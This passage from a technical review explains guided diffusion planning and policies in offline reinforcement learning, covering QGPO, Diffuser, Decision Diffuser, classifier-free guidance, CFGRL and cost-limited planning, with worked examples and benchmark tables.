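Nobody can compute the average exponential directly, because it runs over every clean plan that might lie behind the noisy one. Lu and colleagues train a network $f$ to learn its logarithm instead, with a method called contrastive energy prediction. Each training step takes $K$ clean samples with known returns $\mathcal{J}_1, \dots, \mathcal{J}_K$, adds noise to all of them at the same level, and has $f$ give each noisy sample a score. The loss compares two sets of shares:

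$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{\mathcal{J}_k}}{\sum_j e^{\mathcal{J}_j}}\; \log \frac{e^{f(\tau^i_k)}}{\sum_j e^{f(\tau^i_j)}}.$$

The first fraction is the share a sample should get based on its true return, and the second is the share the network assigns it based only on the noisy version. If four samples have returns of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the sample with a return of 4 should get about 95 per cent and the others under 2 per cent each.

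A given noisy sample could have come from many clean ones, so the network does best by matching the average of $e^{\mathcal{J}}$ over the possibilities, which is the average that exact guidance requires. The shares determine $f$ only up to an added constant, which disappears when the sampler takes the gradient. Lu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a large enough network, the gradient of $f$ is exactly the guidance needed.

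The proof covers a version of the loss that weights each sample by $e^{\mathcal{J}_k}$ without dividing by the sum. Those weights can become enormous, so Lu and colleagues train with the shares shown above. This introduces a bias that shrinks as $K$ grows. They also tried keeping the squared loss but training the network to predict $e^{\mathcal{J}}$ instead of $\mathcal{J}$. That is exact in theory too, but in reinforcement learning it generally did worse than ordinary squared-error guidance because the exponentials made training unstable.

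Lu and colleagues' reinforcement learning system, QGPO, steers single actions, using a learned estimate $Q(s,a)$ in place of the return of a plan. The loss for training the guidance network needs several actions for the same state, but the recordings contain only one. They therefore first have the diffusion model generate 16 or 32 plausible actions for each recorded state.

QGPO averaged 86.6 on the D4RL locomotion tasks, well above Diffuser. This comparison can't isolate the benefit of exact guidance, because QGPO generates actions instead of plans and learns its value estimates differently. Lu and colleagues also scaled the guidance by a factor they tuned for each group of tasks, trying values up to 10, although in theory the factor should be 1. They suspect the guidance network is too small to learn the exact function when the reward is weighted heavily.

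Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Analytic Energy-Guided Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the contrastive loss with a formula. They treat $Q$ as a straight line near some action $\bar a$ and assume that the clean actions behind a noisy one follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The logarithm of the average exponential is then approximately

$$\beta\, Q(s,\bar a) + \beta\, \nabla Q^{\top}(m - \bar a) + \tfrac12 \beta^2 v\, \lVert \nabla Q\rVert^2,$$

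where $\beta$ again sets how much the return counts. The last term reflects the fact that the average exponential rises when the possible outcomes are more spread out. A second network learns to output this value for any noisy action. The method averaged 87.4 on locomotion, less than a point above QGPO. A single bell curve is a poor description of an action that could still go either left or right, which is also the situation in which squared-error guidance goes most wrong.

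### Diffuser on locomotion and block stacking

With its inexact guidance, Diffuser averaged 77.5 on the nine locomotion tasks, about level with the better methods of the time. Janner and colleagues list 77.0 for IQL and 77.6 for CQL, both of which learn action values, and 78.9 for Trajectory Transformer, which generates trajectories piece by piece in time order.

Copying the recorded actions scored 51.9, but Diffuser's improvement over copying was uneven. On recordings of mixed quality, Diffuser scored 93.6 with the one-legged Hopper, where copying scored 18.1, but only 37.7 with HalfCheetah, where copying scored 36.6. Published scores for Diffuser also disagree. Lu and colleagues list its average as 75.3, and on one Hopper task they give 58.5 where Janner and colleagues give 74.3. A gap of two or three points between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

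The block-stacking experiments tested whether one model could serve several purposes. Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser on 10,000 demonstrations that a classical planning program had generated for a simulated robot arm. A score of 100 means a perfectly executed stack, and 0 is the score of a random policy.

| Task | Guidance | Diffuser | CQL | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the tallest possible tower | None | 58.7 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
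| Stack the blocks in a given order | Two guide functions | 45.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Match a new arrangement | Two guide functions | 58.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CQL and BCQ are offline reinforcement learning methods that received the goal as an input in the last two tasks. The tower score comes from unguided sampling, so only the scores of 45.6 and 58.9 are evidence about guidance.

One guide function was a classifier, trained on the demonstrations to recognise whether block A was on top of block B. The other was hand-written and penalised each time step, within roughly the first 64, when the arm was not touching block A. The sampler follows the sum of their gradients to satisfy both, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The contact penalty specified which block to handle and when, so the guidance supplied part of the solution as well as the goal, an advantage that CQL and BCQ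 did not have.

Adding the gradients of separate guide functions is exact for clean trajectories but not for noisy ones. Suppose half the plans that could emerge from a noisy trajectory finish with the right stack, and the other half keep contact with the block. Each guide function would give a 50% chance of success, even though no plan meets both goals. Exact guidance requires the average of the product of the two outcomes, which a sum of separately trained guides gives only if the outcomes are independent.

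### Exploiting a learned reward

Guidance steers generation toward plans with a high predicted return. The prediction can be high because the plan is good or because the predictor overestimates its return, and the gradient doesn't distinguish between the two.

Suppose the predictor is right on average, but its errors vary between equally good plans with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Steering weights each plan by the exponential of its predicted return, so it favours plans whose return the predictor overestimates. If the errors are normally distributed, the average error among the steered plans is $\sigma^2$. A standard deviation of 1 unit of return therefore makes these plans look 1 unit better than they are on average, and a standard deviation of 2 makes them look 4 units better.

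The diffusion model limits this by making implausible plans unlikely, but strong guidance can overpower it. Imagine that a walker's forward lean follows a standard bell curve in the recordings, and that the predicted return rises by 3 for every standard deviation of lean. The product of the two is

$$e^{-x^2/2}\,e^{3x} \;\propto\; e^{-(x-3)^2/2},$$

so the average steered plan leans 3 standard deviations further forward than the average recording. Only about one recording in 740 leans that far. The predictor has almost no data there, and if walkers start to fall over at that angle, it may well have missed it.

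Noise can also cause errors. Each push from the gradient produces a partly denoised plan that may be unlike any noisy recording in the training data, and the predictor must then evaluate that plan. Hu and colleagues identify this as a source of poor guidance in classifier-guided methods.

Janner and colleagues designed Diffuser in 2022 partly to address the exploitation of learned physics models. They merged the model with the planner, so that planning becomes nearly the same as sampling plausible trajectories. As evidence for this approach, they tested Diffuser as the physics model inside conventional optimisers such as MPPI, the classical planner from the maze comparison, and found that the combination performed no better than random.

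The failure shows that predictive accuracy alone does not explain Diffuser's results, since the same network worked in Diffuser's own planning procedure. It doesn't show that MPPI failed because it exploited the model's errors. MPPI proposes action sequences unlike the recordings, and a model trained only on recorded behaviour may predict their consequences badly even if the planner doesn't seek out its errors.

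The 2022 argument also does not cover the reward. Guidance follows the gradient of the separately trained return predictor, much as a conventional planner optimises against the predictions of a physics model. Janner and colleagues did not compare their plans' predicted returns with the returns the robots then collected, a comparison that would have measured how much exploitation remained.

More recent work directly addresses errors in the learned reward. In *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance*, Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026) train diffusion policies by trial and error, using a critic, a network that estimates the return to expect after an action. They found that raw critic gradients can mislead guidance, particularly early in training. Each of their critics outputs a range of estimates, and the system discards the highest ones before averaging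 the rest. In an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot, the policy learned less well when they removed either this step or a second safeguard, which uses one network to choose an action and another to evaluate it.

Ding and colleagues also apply guidance only in the last few denoising steps, where the estimated clean action is realistic enough for the critic to evaluate. They use the guided actions as training targets, and the finished policy runs without guidance. Late guidance may be enough for a single action, but in a long plan the early denoising steps have already determined which corridor to take, and late guidance can do little more than adjust the path within it.

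## What happens when the desired outcome is given to the model as an input?

Guidance by a return predictor depends on a second network and amplifies that network's errors. Engineers can avoid the predictor by giving the desired return to the denoising network as an input. During training, the denoising network receives each recorded trajectory with its return. To generate a plan, the engineer then supplies the return they want. The input can also be a goal, a skill or a limit on cost.

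### Extrapolating between two predictions

Most of these systems amplify the input with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) for image generation. Training changes in only one respect. In a random fraction of the training steps, the program replaces the label $y$ with a blank value, $\varnothing$. The same network therefore learns to predict the noise both with and without the label. At each denoising step, the sampler runs the network both ways and combines the results:

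$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, \varnothing, i) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, y, i) - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, \varnothing, i)\big].$$

Suppose the network predicts noise of 0.30 in a joint angle without the label and 0.40 with it. A guidance weight of $w = 0$ gives 0.30, which ignores the label, and $w = 1$ gives 0.40, which is plain conditioning. At $w = 1.5$ the result is 0.45, which is further from the unlabelled prediction than the labelled prediction is.

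Papers write this rule in two ways, so published weights need converting. Ho and Salimans use $(1+w')\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, y, i) - w'\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, \varnothing, i)$, which is the same rule with $w = w' + 1$. *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) also uses this form, so a weight of 4 in that paper is $w = 5$ here.

The difference between the two predictions works as a guide because of Bayes' rule. Predicted noise is a rescaled score, and the score with the label minus the score without it is

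$$\nabla \log p_i(\tau^i \mid y) - \nabla \log p_i(\tau^i) = \nabla \log p_i(y \mid \tau^i).$$

This is the gradient that a perfect classifier of noisy trajectories would supply, obtained without training one. Multiplying it by $w$ steers generation towards

$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\,p(y \mid \tau)^w.$$

For example, suppose a plan specifies only which of two corridors to take, and 90 per cent of recorded trips went left. Half of the trips on the right earned a high return, compared with only 2 per cent of those on the left. When the model is given the label "high return", the share of plans that go right rises from 10 per cent at $w=0$ to 74 per cent at $w=1$ and 99 per cent at $w=2$.

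At $w = 1$, a perfectly trained network has the correct score at every noise level, so it avoids the error that Diffuser's return predictor makes in the early denoising steps. Above $w = 1$, the guidance is approximate again, because the formula averages $p(y \mid \tau^0)$ over the clean plans that could have produced the noisy one and then raises the average to the power $w$, whereas exact guidance would apply the power before averaging.

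Ho and Salimans also worried that following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an input slightly to fool a classifier. A steered sample may therefore score well only because it exploits the classifier's mistakes. Classifier-free guidance has no separate classifier to fool, but it extrapolates from two imperfect predictions, and their difference is not generally the gradient of any function.

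### Decision Diffuser

In *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?*, Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) applied this method to planning. They wanted to get high returns without learning a value function, because value estimates can be unstable and often overrate actions that don't appear in the recordings. They trained their system, Decision Diffuser, on trajectories each labelled with its return, scaled between 0 and 1. When using the trained system, they always requested the maximum return, 1.

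Unlike Diffuser, it generates only states. A separate small network, the inverse dynamics model, looks at two consecutive states and outputs the action that leads from one to the other:

$$a_t = f_\phi(s_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Ajay and colleagues separated actions from states because actions are often harder to model. Some actions are discrete, and others, such as motor torques, change abruptly from one time step to the next.

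The sampler fixes the start of a noisy plan to up to 20 recently observed states, then runs 100 denoising steps with guidance. The inverse dynamics model uses the current state and the next planned state to compute one action, which the robot executes before replanning. Ajay and colleagues dropped the label in a quarter of the training steps and used guidance weights from 1.2 to 1.8, depending on the task.

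They also halved the variance of the random noise added at each denoising step, which they call low-temperature sampling. This keeps the plans closer to the most probable ones. On one Hopper dataset, the score was 111.8 with half the usual variance, 107.1 with the full variance and 104.3 with no noise.

Decision Diffuser averaged 81.8 on the nine D4RL locomotion tasks, compared with 78.9 for Trajectory Transformer and 75.3 for Diffuser, as listed by Ajay and colleagues. In Franka Kitchen it averaged 61, compared with 51.2 for CQL and 44.8 for copying the recorded actions. Later planners have scored higher on locomotion. *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning* (2026) reports an average of 87.9.

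The improvement over Diffuser doesn't come from classifier-free guidance alone. Ajay and colleagues also tested CondDiffuser, which uses classifier-free guidance but generates states and actions together, as Diffuser does.

| Hopper recordings | Diffuser | CondDiffuser | Decision Diffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert behaviour | 107.6 | 111.3 | 111.8 |
| Medium behaviour | 58.5 | 66.3 | 79.3 |
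| Mixed behaviour from training | 96.8 | 76.5 | 100 |
| Average | 87.6 | 84.7 | 97.0 |

Changing the guidance raised the scores on two datasets but lowered the third so much that the average fell. Adding the inverse dynamics model raised all three scores. In a block-pushing task, the two conditioned systems performed about equally well with smooth position commands, at 87.3 and 87.8 per cent success. With jerky torque commands, CondDiffuser fell to 71.8 per cent and Decision Diffuser only to 84.7. Lu and colleagues, in their comparison of planner designs, likewise found that generating actions separately made little difference in Maze2D but helped considerably in Franka Kitchen and AntMaze.

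Planning was slow, taking 1.26 seconds per action on average. Starting from the previous plan and running 40 denoising steps cut this to 0.48 seconds with no loss in performance, and running only 5 steps cut it to 0.06 seconds but lowered the score by up to a fifth.

### An average of 3.0 in AntMaze

Ajay and colleagues did not report AntMaze results for Decision Diffuser. The score usually quoted comes from Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *CleanDiffuser*, a software library that reimplements nine diffusion methods. Their version scored 8.0 and 4.0 on the two medium-maze datasets and 0.0 on both large-maze datasets, an average of 3.0. *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the 3.0 and reports 83.4 for its own planner.

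A faulty reimplementation probably doesn't explain the result, since the same code averaged 83.2 on locomotion and 65.8 in Franka Kitchen, slightly better than the original. But Ajay and colleagues published no settings for AntMaze, so better tuning might have raised the AntMaze score.

Lu and colleagues' planner also generates only states and recovers actions with an inverse dynamics model, yet it averaged 83.2 in AntMaze, so planning with states alone isn't the cause either. Their planner generates plans without return guidance and picks the one a critic scores highest, but it also uses a transformer and plans in strides of several time steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guidance. Dong and colleagues suspect that diffusion planners are sensitive to guidance and easily produce trajectories unlike the recordings. Diffuser, which uses a reward gradient, also did badly in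 their tests, averaging 13.3.

AntMaze probably makes the problem worse by giving a reward only on arrival. A recording that covers half the route and then stops gets no reward, just like one that goes nowhere, so the return label cannot show that the first half was useful. Ajay and colleagues used a much more informative reward when they showed that Decision Diffuser could join recordings. They trained it on 500 trips from A to B and 500 from B to C, with a reward at every time step for being close to C, and it produced a route from A to C.

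A model that copied the recorded distribution exactly would not produce a route from A through B to C, because every recorded trip from A ended at B. Whether a model joins trips depends on how the network generalises. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) argue in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* that policies conditioned on return cannot, in general, join trajectories, even with unlimited data. Methods that learn values can join them, because they pass the value of reaching C back through B to A.

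*DPDP* (2026) provides further evidence that planning itself is not the problem in these mazes. Its planner and its value-trained policy performed about equally well, and combining them worked better on average than using either alone.

### A requested return is not a command

When someone requests a return of 100, the model generates behaviour that resembles the recordings that earned 100. Those recordings may have earned it through good decisions or through luck. Brandfonbrener and colleagues write the policy that results from unlimited data and perfect training as

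$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \mu(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)},$$

where $\mu$ is the recorded behaviour and $g$ is the requested return. An action becomes more likely if it often preceded a return of exactly $g$, whatever else it led to.

In one example, the recordings contain two actions equally often. With a risk level of 0.1, the safe action always earns 0.9, while the gamble earns 1 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing, so it averages 0.1. Only the gamble earned 1 in the recordings, so a policy given a target return of 1 gambles every time. A target of 0.9 would solve the problem, but choosing it requires knowing which return is sensible.

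Sometimes no requested outcome produces the best available behaviour. In another of their examples, two actions each earn either 1 or 0. The good action has a 90% chance of earning 1 but makes up only 10% of the recordings, while the bad action has a 10% chance and makes up the other 90%. Each action therefore accounts for half of the recorded 1s, so a policy asked for 1 chooses each half the time. It earns 0.5 on average, although always choosing the good action would earn 0.9.

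Classifier-free guidance would largely fix this second case. At $w = 2$, the ideal share of the good action rises from 50 to 90 per cent. Guidance cannot help in the first case, because the safe action never produced a return of 1 and so has probability zero at any positive weight. Stronger guidance favours the action most likely to produce the requested return, which may not be the action with the highest average return.

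A plan made of states can also include a lucky event, such as a block that happens to bounce towards its target. The inverse dynamics model will still output an action for that step, but the action cannot make the bounce happen.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a positive result. Suppose an episode has $H$ time steps with rewards between 0 and 1. At least a fraction $c$ of recordings from each starting state must have earned the requested return, and each transition may depart from a fixed rule with probability at most $\delta$. The request must also fall by the amount of each reward as the agent collects it. Then

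$$\text{requested return} - \text{average return obtained} \;\le\; \delta\left(\frac1c + 2\right)H^2.$$

In a deterministic world, $\delta$ is zero and the policy's return is at least what was requested. But the bound weakens quickly as randomness increases. If an episode has 100 time steps, one transition in a thousand is irregular, and a tenth of the recordings have the requested return, the bound allows a shortfall of 120, which is more than the highest possible return of 100.

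The requested return must account for rewards already collected because the attainable return changes during an episode. If a robot arm earns one point for each of four objects it puts in place, it can meet a request for four points at the start, but not after placing the third object, when only one point remains. Earlier return-conditioned methods therefore subtract each reward from the request, whereas Decision Diffuser keeps requesting a return of 1. This is reasonable for a running task, where the attainable return changes little from one stride to the next, but less so for a task with a limited number of rewards. Requesting a higher return than any in the recordings is a separate problem.

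Ajay and colleagues measured the effect of randomness in the block-pushing task by replacing the chosen action with a random one at some fraction of the time steps. For each fraction, they collected new recordings and retrained every method. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Share of random actions | Decision Diffuser | Diffuser | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.7 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| 5% | 77.3 | 63.2 | 61.8 |
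| 10% | 53.2 | 52.3 | 51.2 |
| 15% | 41.3 | 41.6 | 42.2 |

Decision Diffuser's lead of more than 11 points disappeared once a tenth of the actions were random. Ajay and colleagues attribute this to confusing luck with skill, and cite *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022), which argues against return conditioning in random environments. The result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, because random actions made the task harder for every method. As a remedy, they suggest conditioning on predicted information about future states instead of return.

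### A label for above-average actions

*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) replaces the requested return with a simpler label. Its method, CFGRL, trains a policy that generates single actions by flow matching. Each recorded action gets the label 1 if its advantage is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The advantage is $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, the action's expected return minus the average over the actions that the recorded behaviour takes in that state. Training drops the label a tenth of the time, and sampling always uses the label 1.

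The label removes the mistake in both examples above. In the first, the average action is worth 0.5, so the safe action has an advantage of 0.4 and the gamble −0.4. In the second, the average is 0.18 and only the good action is above it. The request also never needs adjusting during an episode, because every state has at least one action that is no worse than average. The drawback is that this method requires first learning a value function, which Decision Diffuser was designed to avoid, and errors in that function will mislabel actions.

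Frans and colleagues prove a theorem about policies of the form

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \hat\pi(a \mid s)\, f\big(A(s,a)\big),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the reference policy, here the recorded behaviour, and $A$ is its true advantage. If $f$ is bounded, never negative and never decreases as the advantage rises, the expected return of $\pi$ is at least that of $\hat\pi$. (The function must also be measurable, a technical condition that any practical choice meets.) Raising $f$ to a power $w \ge 0$ preserves these properties, so the result covers every such guidance weight.

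The proof first considers a single state, where $f$ shifts probability towards actions with higher advantage. Both $f$ and the action's value rise with the advantage, so by Chebyshev's sum inequality the average value of the chosen action cannot fall. The proof then uses a classic result in reinforcement learning: if a new policy's choices are at least as good on average as the old policy's in every state, assuming the old policy is followed afterwards, then using the new policy throughout is also at least as good.

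The theorem assumes exact advantages and exact sampling from the product, and it doesn't quantify the improvement. It compares each guided policy only with the reference and does not imply that $w = 3$ is better than $w = 1$, since the advantages describe what happens when the reference policy takes over after one action.

With a 0-or-1 label, the ideal policy is the same at every positive weight $w$, because raising 0 or 1 to a positive power doesn't change it. Frans and colleagues note this, but found that changing $w$ could still improve performance. The theorem doesn't explain this improvement, which must come from imperfections in the network and sampler.

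For offline reinforcement learning, they tested CFGRL on nine tasks from OGBench, a set of simulated navigation and manipulation problems, and eight robot-arm tasks from Robomimic. All methods used the same learned value function. The closest competitor, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), trains on the recorded actions but gives better ones more weight. FQL, another competitor, trains a policy to maximise the value function while staying near the recordings. Averaged over the tasks, the scores were:

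| Method | OGBench | Robomimic |
|---|---|---|
| CFGRL | 36.8 | 56.3 |
| AWR with a diffusion policy | 27.8 | 45.6 |
| FQL | 27.1 | 38.0 |

CFGRL came first or tied for first on all eight Robomimic tasks but on only five of the nine OGBench tasks. OGBench results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 43 points in one maze. Frans and colleagues tuned each method's main setting for each task. They could change CFGRL's setting, $w$, without retraining, but had to retrain the other methods for every value.

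CFGRL can also work without a value function if the label is a goal. During training, each action is labelled with a state that the recording reached later. The conditioned policy is then proportional to the recorded behaviour times the chance of reaching the goal after each action. Lucky outcomes are not a problem here, because the policy should increase the chance of reaching the goal. This chance varies continuously between actions, so the guidance weight matters in theory as well as in practice.

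Ordinary imitation with goals as inputs corresponds to $w = 1$. Frans and colleagues compared it with $w = 3$ on 17 tasks with direct access to the state and 7 with camera images. They also tried a two-level version, in which one policy proposes intermediate goals and another pursues them. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Setting | $w=1$ | $w=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| State-based, 17 tasks | 19.4 | 24.4 |
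| Camera images, 7 tasks | 10.0 | 16.9 |
| State-based with two levels, 17 tasks | 27.9 | 40.6 |

Success rose from 4 to 30 per cent in the giant point-robot maze and from 13 to 37 per cent in one camera-based cube task. It fell on some other tasks, such as a large maze where the two-level version dropped from 75 to 57 per cent, and it stayed at zero throughout on the hardest puzzle. All of these experiments were in simulation. Frans and colleagues present CFGRL as a replacement for only one component of reinforcement learning, the step that turns a value function into a policy.

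### Several conditions at once

A network trained on one condition at a time can still combine several during generation. Ajay and colleagues add up the separate differences:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, \varnothing, i) + w\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, y_k, i) - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, \varnothing, i)\big].$$

The derivation assumes that the conditions are independent once the trajectory is known. This assumption can hold for finished plans but fail for noisy ones, as it can for the sum of guide functions in Diffuser.

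In the simplest test of Decision Diffuser, a point robot moves on a plane with two circles around the same centre, with radii of 0.7 and 1. Each recording has one of two labels: the robot finished inside the larger circle, or it finished outside the smaller one. When Decision Diffuser was given only one of these conditions, the robot met it every time. When it was given both, the robot finished in the ring between the circles 91.3 per cent of the time, although no label described the ring. However, some of the recordings already ended in the ring. If the recorded endpoints inside the larger circle were spread evenly, about half were there.

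In a harder test with block stacking, each of 10,000 demonstrations satisfied one constraint, such as "block A is higher than block B". Given a single constraint, Decision Diffuser succeeded 58.0 per cent of the time at stacking and 62.7 per cent at rearranging. Given several constraints together, which no demonstration had covered, it succeeded 60.3 and 67.2 per cent of the time. Combining constraints therefore did not measurably reduce success on these tasks.

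Ajay and colleagues then combined gaits. They trained their model on 2,500 demonstrations of a four-legged robot in each of three gaits (bounding, pacing and trotting), and used a classifier to identify the gait at each moment. When they asked for bounding alone, the robot bounded 98.2 per cent of the time. When they asked for bounding and pacing, it spent about 60 per cent of the time in one and 39 per cent in the other (the paper's text and table disagree about which was which). The robot switched between the two gaits rather than blending them into a new one.

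Conditions have to be combined through the network's predictions. When Ajay and colleagues instead added the two gait labels and fed the sum to the network, it failed to produce any gait, because it had never received such an input in training. Subtracting the difference between the predictions with and without a condition, instead of adding it, steers away from that condition, which gives "not". The method has no direct way to express "or", which would require knowing how probable a trajectory is under each condition. If the conditions contradict each other, the plans become incoherent.

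### A cost limit combined with a reward

Some conditions are limits that a plan must respect, while others are preferences. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a different steering method for each. A robot in their setting collects reward but also incurs a cost for unsafe events, and the total cost must stay below a limit $l$ that may change after training. The ideal distribution of plans is

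$$p^*(\tau \mid l) \propto p(\tau)\;\mathbf{1}[C(\tau) \le l]\;\exp\big(\lambda R(\tau)\big),$$

where $C$ is the total cost, $R$ is the return, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward, and the middle factor is 1 for plans within the limit and 0 for all others.

Unlike the reward term, the limit has no gradient to follow, because the middle factor is flat on both sides of the boundary and jumps at it. Earlier planners trained a network to predict cost from noisy plans and followed its gradient, but Chen and colleagues found that such predictions often correlated poorly with the true cost. Their system, SDGD, therefore gives the limit to the denoising network as an input, amplifies its influence with classifier-free guidance, and adds the gradient of a reward predictor.

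The reward gradient can undo this when the recordings with the highest returns are also the costly ones. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues change the reward predictor's training targets. If a recorded trajectory incurs any cost in its first few time steps, which the robot would execute before replanning, they subtract a penalty from its target that is larger than any possible difference in return. Later costs don't trigger the penalty, because a new plan can still avoid them. Without the penalty, strong reward guidance pushed costs over the limit.

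Swapping the two methods, so that a gradient handled cost and classifier-free guidance handled reward, broke the limit on every task they tried. With a simulated Hopper, the cost was 1.92 times the limit after the swap, against 0.34 before it, and the reward was lower as well. The balance between the two kinds of guidance also mattered. At the strongest reward setting in a set of driving tasks, raising the classifier-free weight from $w = 2$ to $w = 3$ brought the cost from 1.84 times the limit down to 0.87, while the reward slipped from 0.51 to 0.46. (Chen and colleagues' sampling formula uses the other convention, so they list these weights as 1 and 2.)

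SDGD kept the average cost within the limit on 36 of the 38 simulated robot and driving tasks in the DSRL benchmark. The next best method did so on 27, and TREBI, a diffusion planner that relies on gradients for safety, did so on 15. One trained SDGD model also adapted when the limit rose from 1 to 3 to 10 within a single episode.

These are averages over 60 test episodes per task, so they don't show that every episode was safe. On several tasks the average was 0.98 of the limit, so many individual episodes could have exceeded it. On one of the two failed tasks, a simulated drone flying in circles, the average cost was more than four times the limit. The network learned the limit from examples, and the sampler doesn't check finished plans against it.

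## How strong should guidance be, and when is it better to select among samples?

Engineers usually find the guidance weight by trial and error, and the best value can differ a thousandfold between tasks, as it did in Diffuser's settings. In image generation, a higher weight makes pictures match the prompt more closely and vary less. With robots, it can either improve the behaviour or ruin it.

### A kitchen robot with too much guidance

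In *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion policy on 566 human demonstrations in the simulated Franka Kitchen. In each demonstration, a person uses the robot arm to do four of seven possible tasks. The policy receives the two latest observations, but no goal or reward, and has to act as a person would.

They then used classifier-free guidance to strengthen the influence of the observation, which they blanked out in a tenth of the training steps. They tried weights of $w = 1$, 2, 5 and 9 (0, 1, 4 and 8 in the paper's convention). The table gives percentages of trials, averaged over three training runs.

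| Guidance weight $w$ | Completed four tasks | Microwave first | Kettle first | Bottom burner first | Other first task, or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 62.3 | 29.7 | 7.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 61 | 57.3 | 30.0 | 12.7 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 45 | 52.7 | 28.3 | 17.0 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 8 | 24.0 | 26.7 | 24.7 | 25.6 |
| Human demonstrations | 98 | 58.3 | 31.6 | 10.1 | 0.0 |

(The paper's guidance table lists 63 per cent completion for humans, but its main results give 98.)

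The strongest guidance nearly eliminated successful trials. It also more than tripled the share that began with the bottom burner, which people chose first only a tenth of the time. Pearce and colleagues trace this to what the guidance formula rewards. With the observation $o$ as the condition, guidance steers towards

$$\tilde p(a \mid o) \propto p(a)\,p(o \mid a)^w.$$

The factor $p(o \mid a)$ is the probability that an action $a$ in the recordings was recorded with observation $o$. It is high for actions that occur almost only in that situation. Users usually want a picture that fits their prompt and no other, but the right action for a robot may be common in every situation.

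In their small grid-world example, an agent moves straight ahead from its starting square to a junction, where it goes straight on 90 per cent of the time and turns right 10 per cent. In every other square it goes straight. The right turn happens only at the junction, so $p(o \mid \text{right}) = 1$. A run of three observations contains 2.9 straight moves on average, 0.9 of them at the junction, so $p(o \mid \text{straight}) = 0.9/2.9 = 0.31$. Each unit of weight $w$ above 1 therefore multiplies the odds of the right turn by about 3.2. The agent turns right 10 per cent of the time at $w=1$, 26 per cent at $w=2$ and 92 per cent at $w=5$.

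This explains the extra starts at the bottom burner better than it explains the failures. People who started there finished four tasks, so an unusual first choice should not stop the robot from finishing. But guidance also favours unusual joint movements at each of the 280 time steps, and strong extrapolation can produce movements that no demonstration contains.

### Blanking the label but keeping the state

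Frans and colleagues found nearly the opposite with CFGRL, which conditions on a goal or on a label for above-average actions. Performance on their 17 state-based tasks generally rose with $w$. On some tasks it fell again when $w$ went beyond a certain point, probably because the policy had moved too far from the recorded behaviour.

A difference in training could reconcile the two results. Pearce and colleagues blank out the observation itself, while Frans and colleagues blank out only the goal or label, so both of their predictions still depend on the current state. Guidance then amplifies different ratios:

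$$\frac{p(a \mid o)}{p(a)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\pi(a \mid s, g)}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The ratio on the left measures how much more common an action is in this situation than elsewhere. The ratio on the right measures how much more common an action is, within the same state, among recordings that went on to reach the goal $g$.

Suppose the goal in the grid world lies beyond the junction, and recorded runs reached it 60 per cent of the time after going straight and 30 per cent after turning right. If guidance keeps the state and blanks only the goal, the share of straight moves at the junction rises from 90 per cent at $w=0$ to 95 per cent at $w=1$ and 99 per cent at $w=3$. Straight moves are common in other squares, but that does not affect these percentages.

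Pearce and colleagues note a similar contrast with Decision Diffuser, where guidance helped to enforce conditions on reward, skills and constraints. But neither paper reports a direct test of the explanation, such as training the same kitchen policy twice, once blanking the observation and once blanking a goal. Part of the disagreement may also come from the much larger weights that Pearce and colleagues tried. Frans and colleagues chose weights between 1 and 3 for offline reinforcement learning and used 3 for their main goal-reaching results. At $w=2$, the kitchen policy had lost only two percentage points, and Pearce and colleagues tried nothing between 2 and 5.

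Frans and colleagues found that a single network making both predictions generally performed better and handled extrapolation better than two separate networks. They suggest that shared internal representations make the difference between the two predictions more reliable.

### Guidance misses its own target

Even with a perfect network, guidance is only approximate above $w=1$, and an example with a single number shows the size of the error. Let $x$ be a robot's distance to the left or right of a corridor's centre line. Across all recordings it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2, and among recordings with the desired label it has mean 0 and variance 1. At $w=2$, the formula describes

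$$\tilde p(x) \propto \frac{p(x \mid y)^2}{p(x)} \propto e^{-x^2}\,e^{x^2/4} = e^{-3x^2/4},$$

which is a bell curve with variance 2/3.

The sampler works with noisy versions of the two curves. Adding noise of variance $s$ raises their variances to $2+s$ and $1+s$, so the guided score is

$$-x\left(\frac{2}{1+s} - \frac{1}{2+s}\right), \qquad\text{but it should be}\qquad -\frac{x}{2/3+s}.$$

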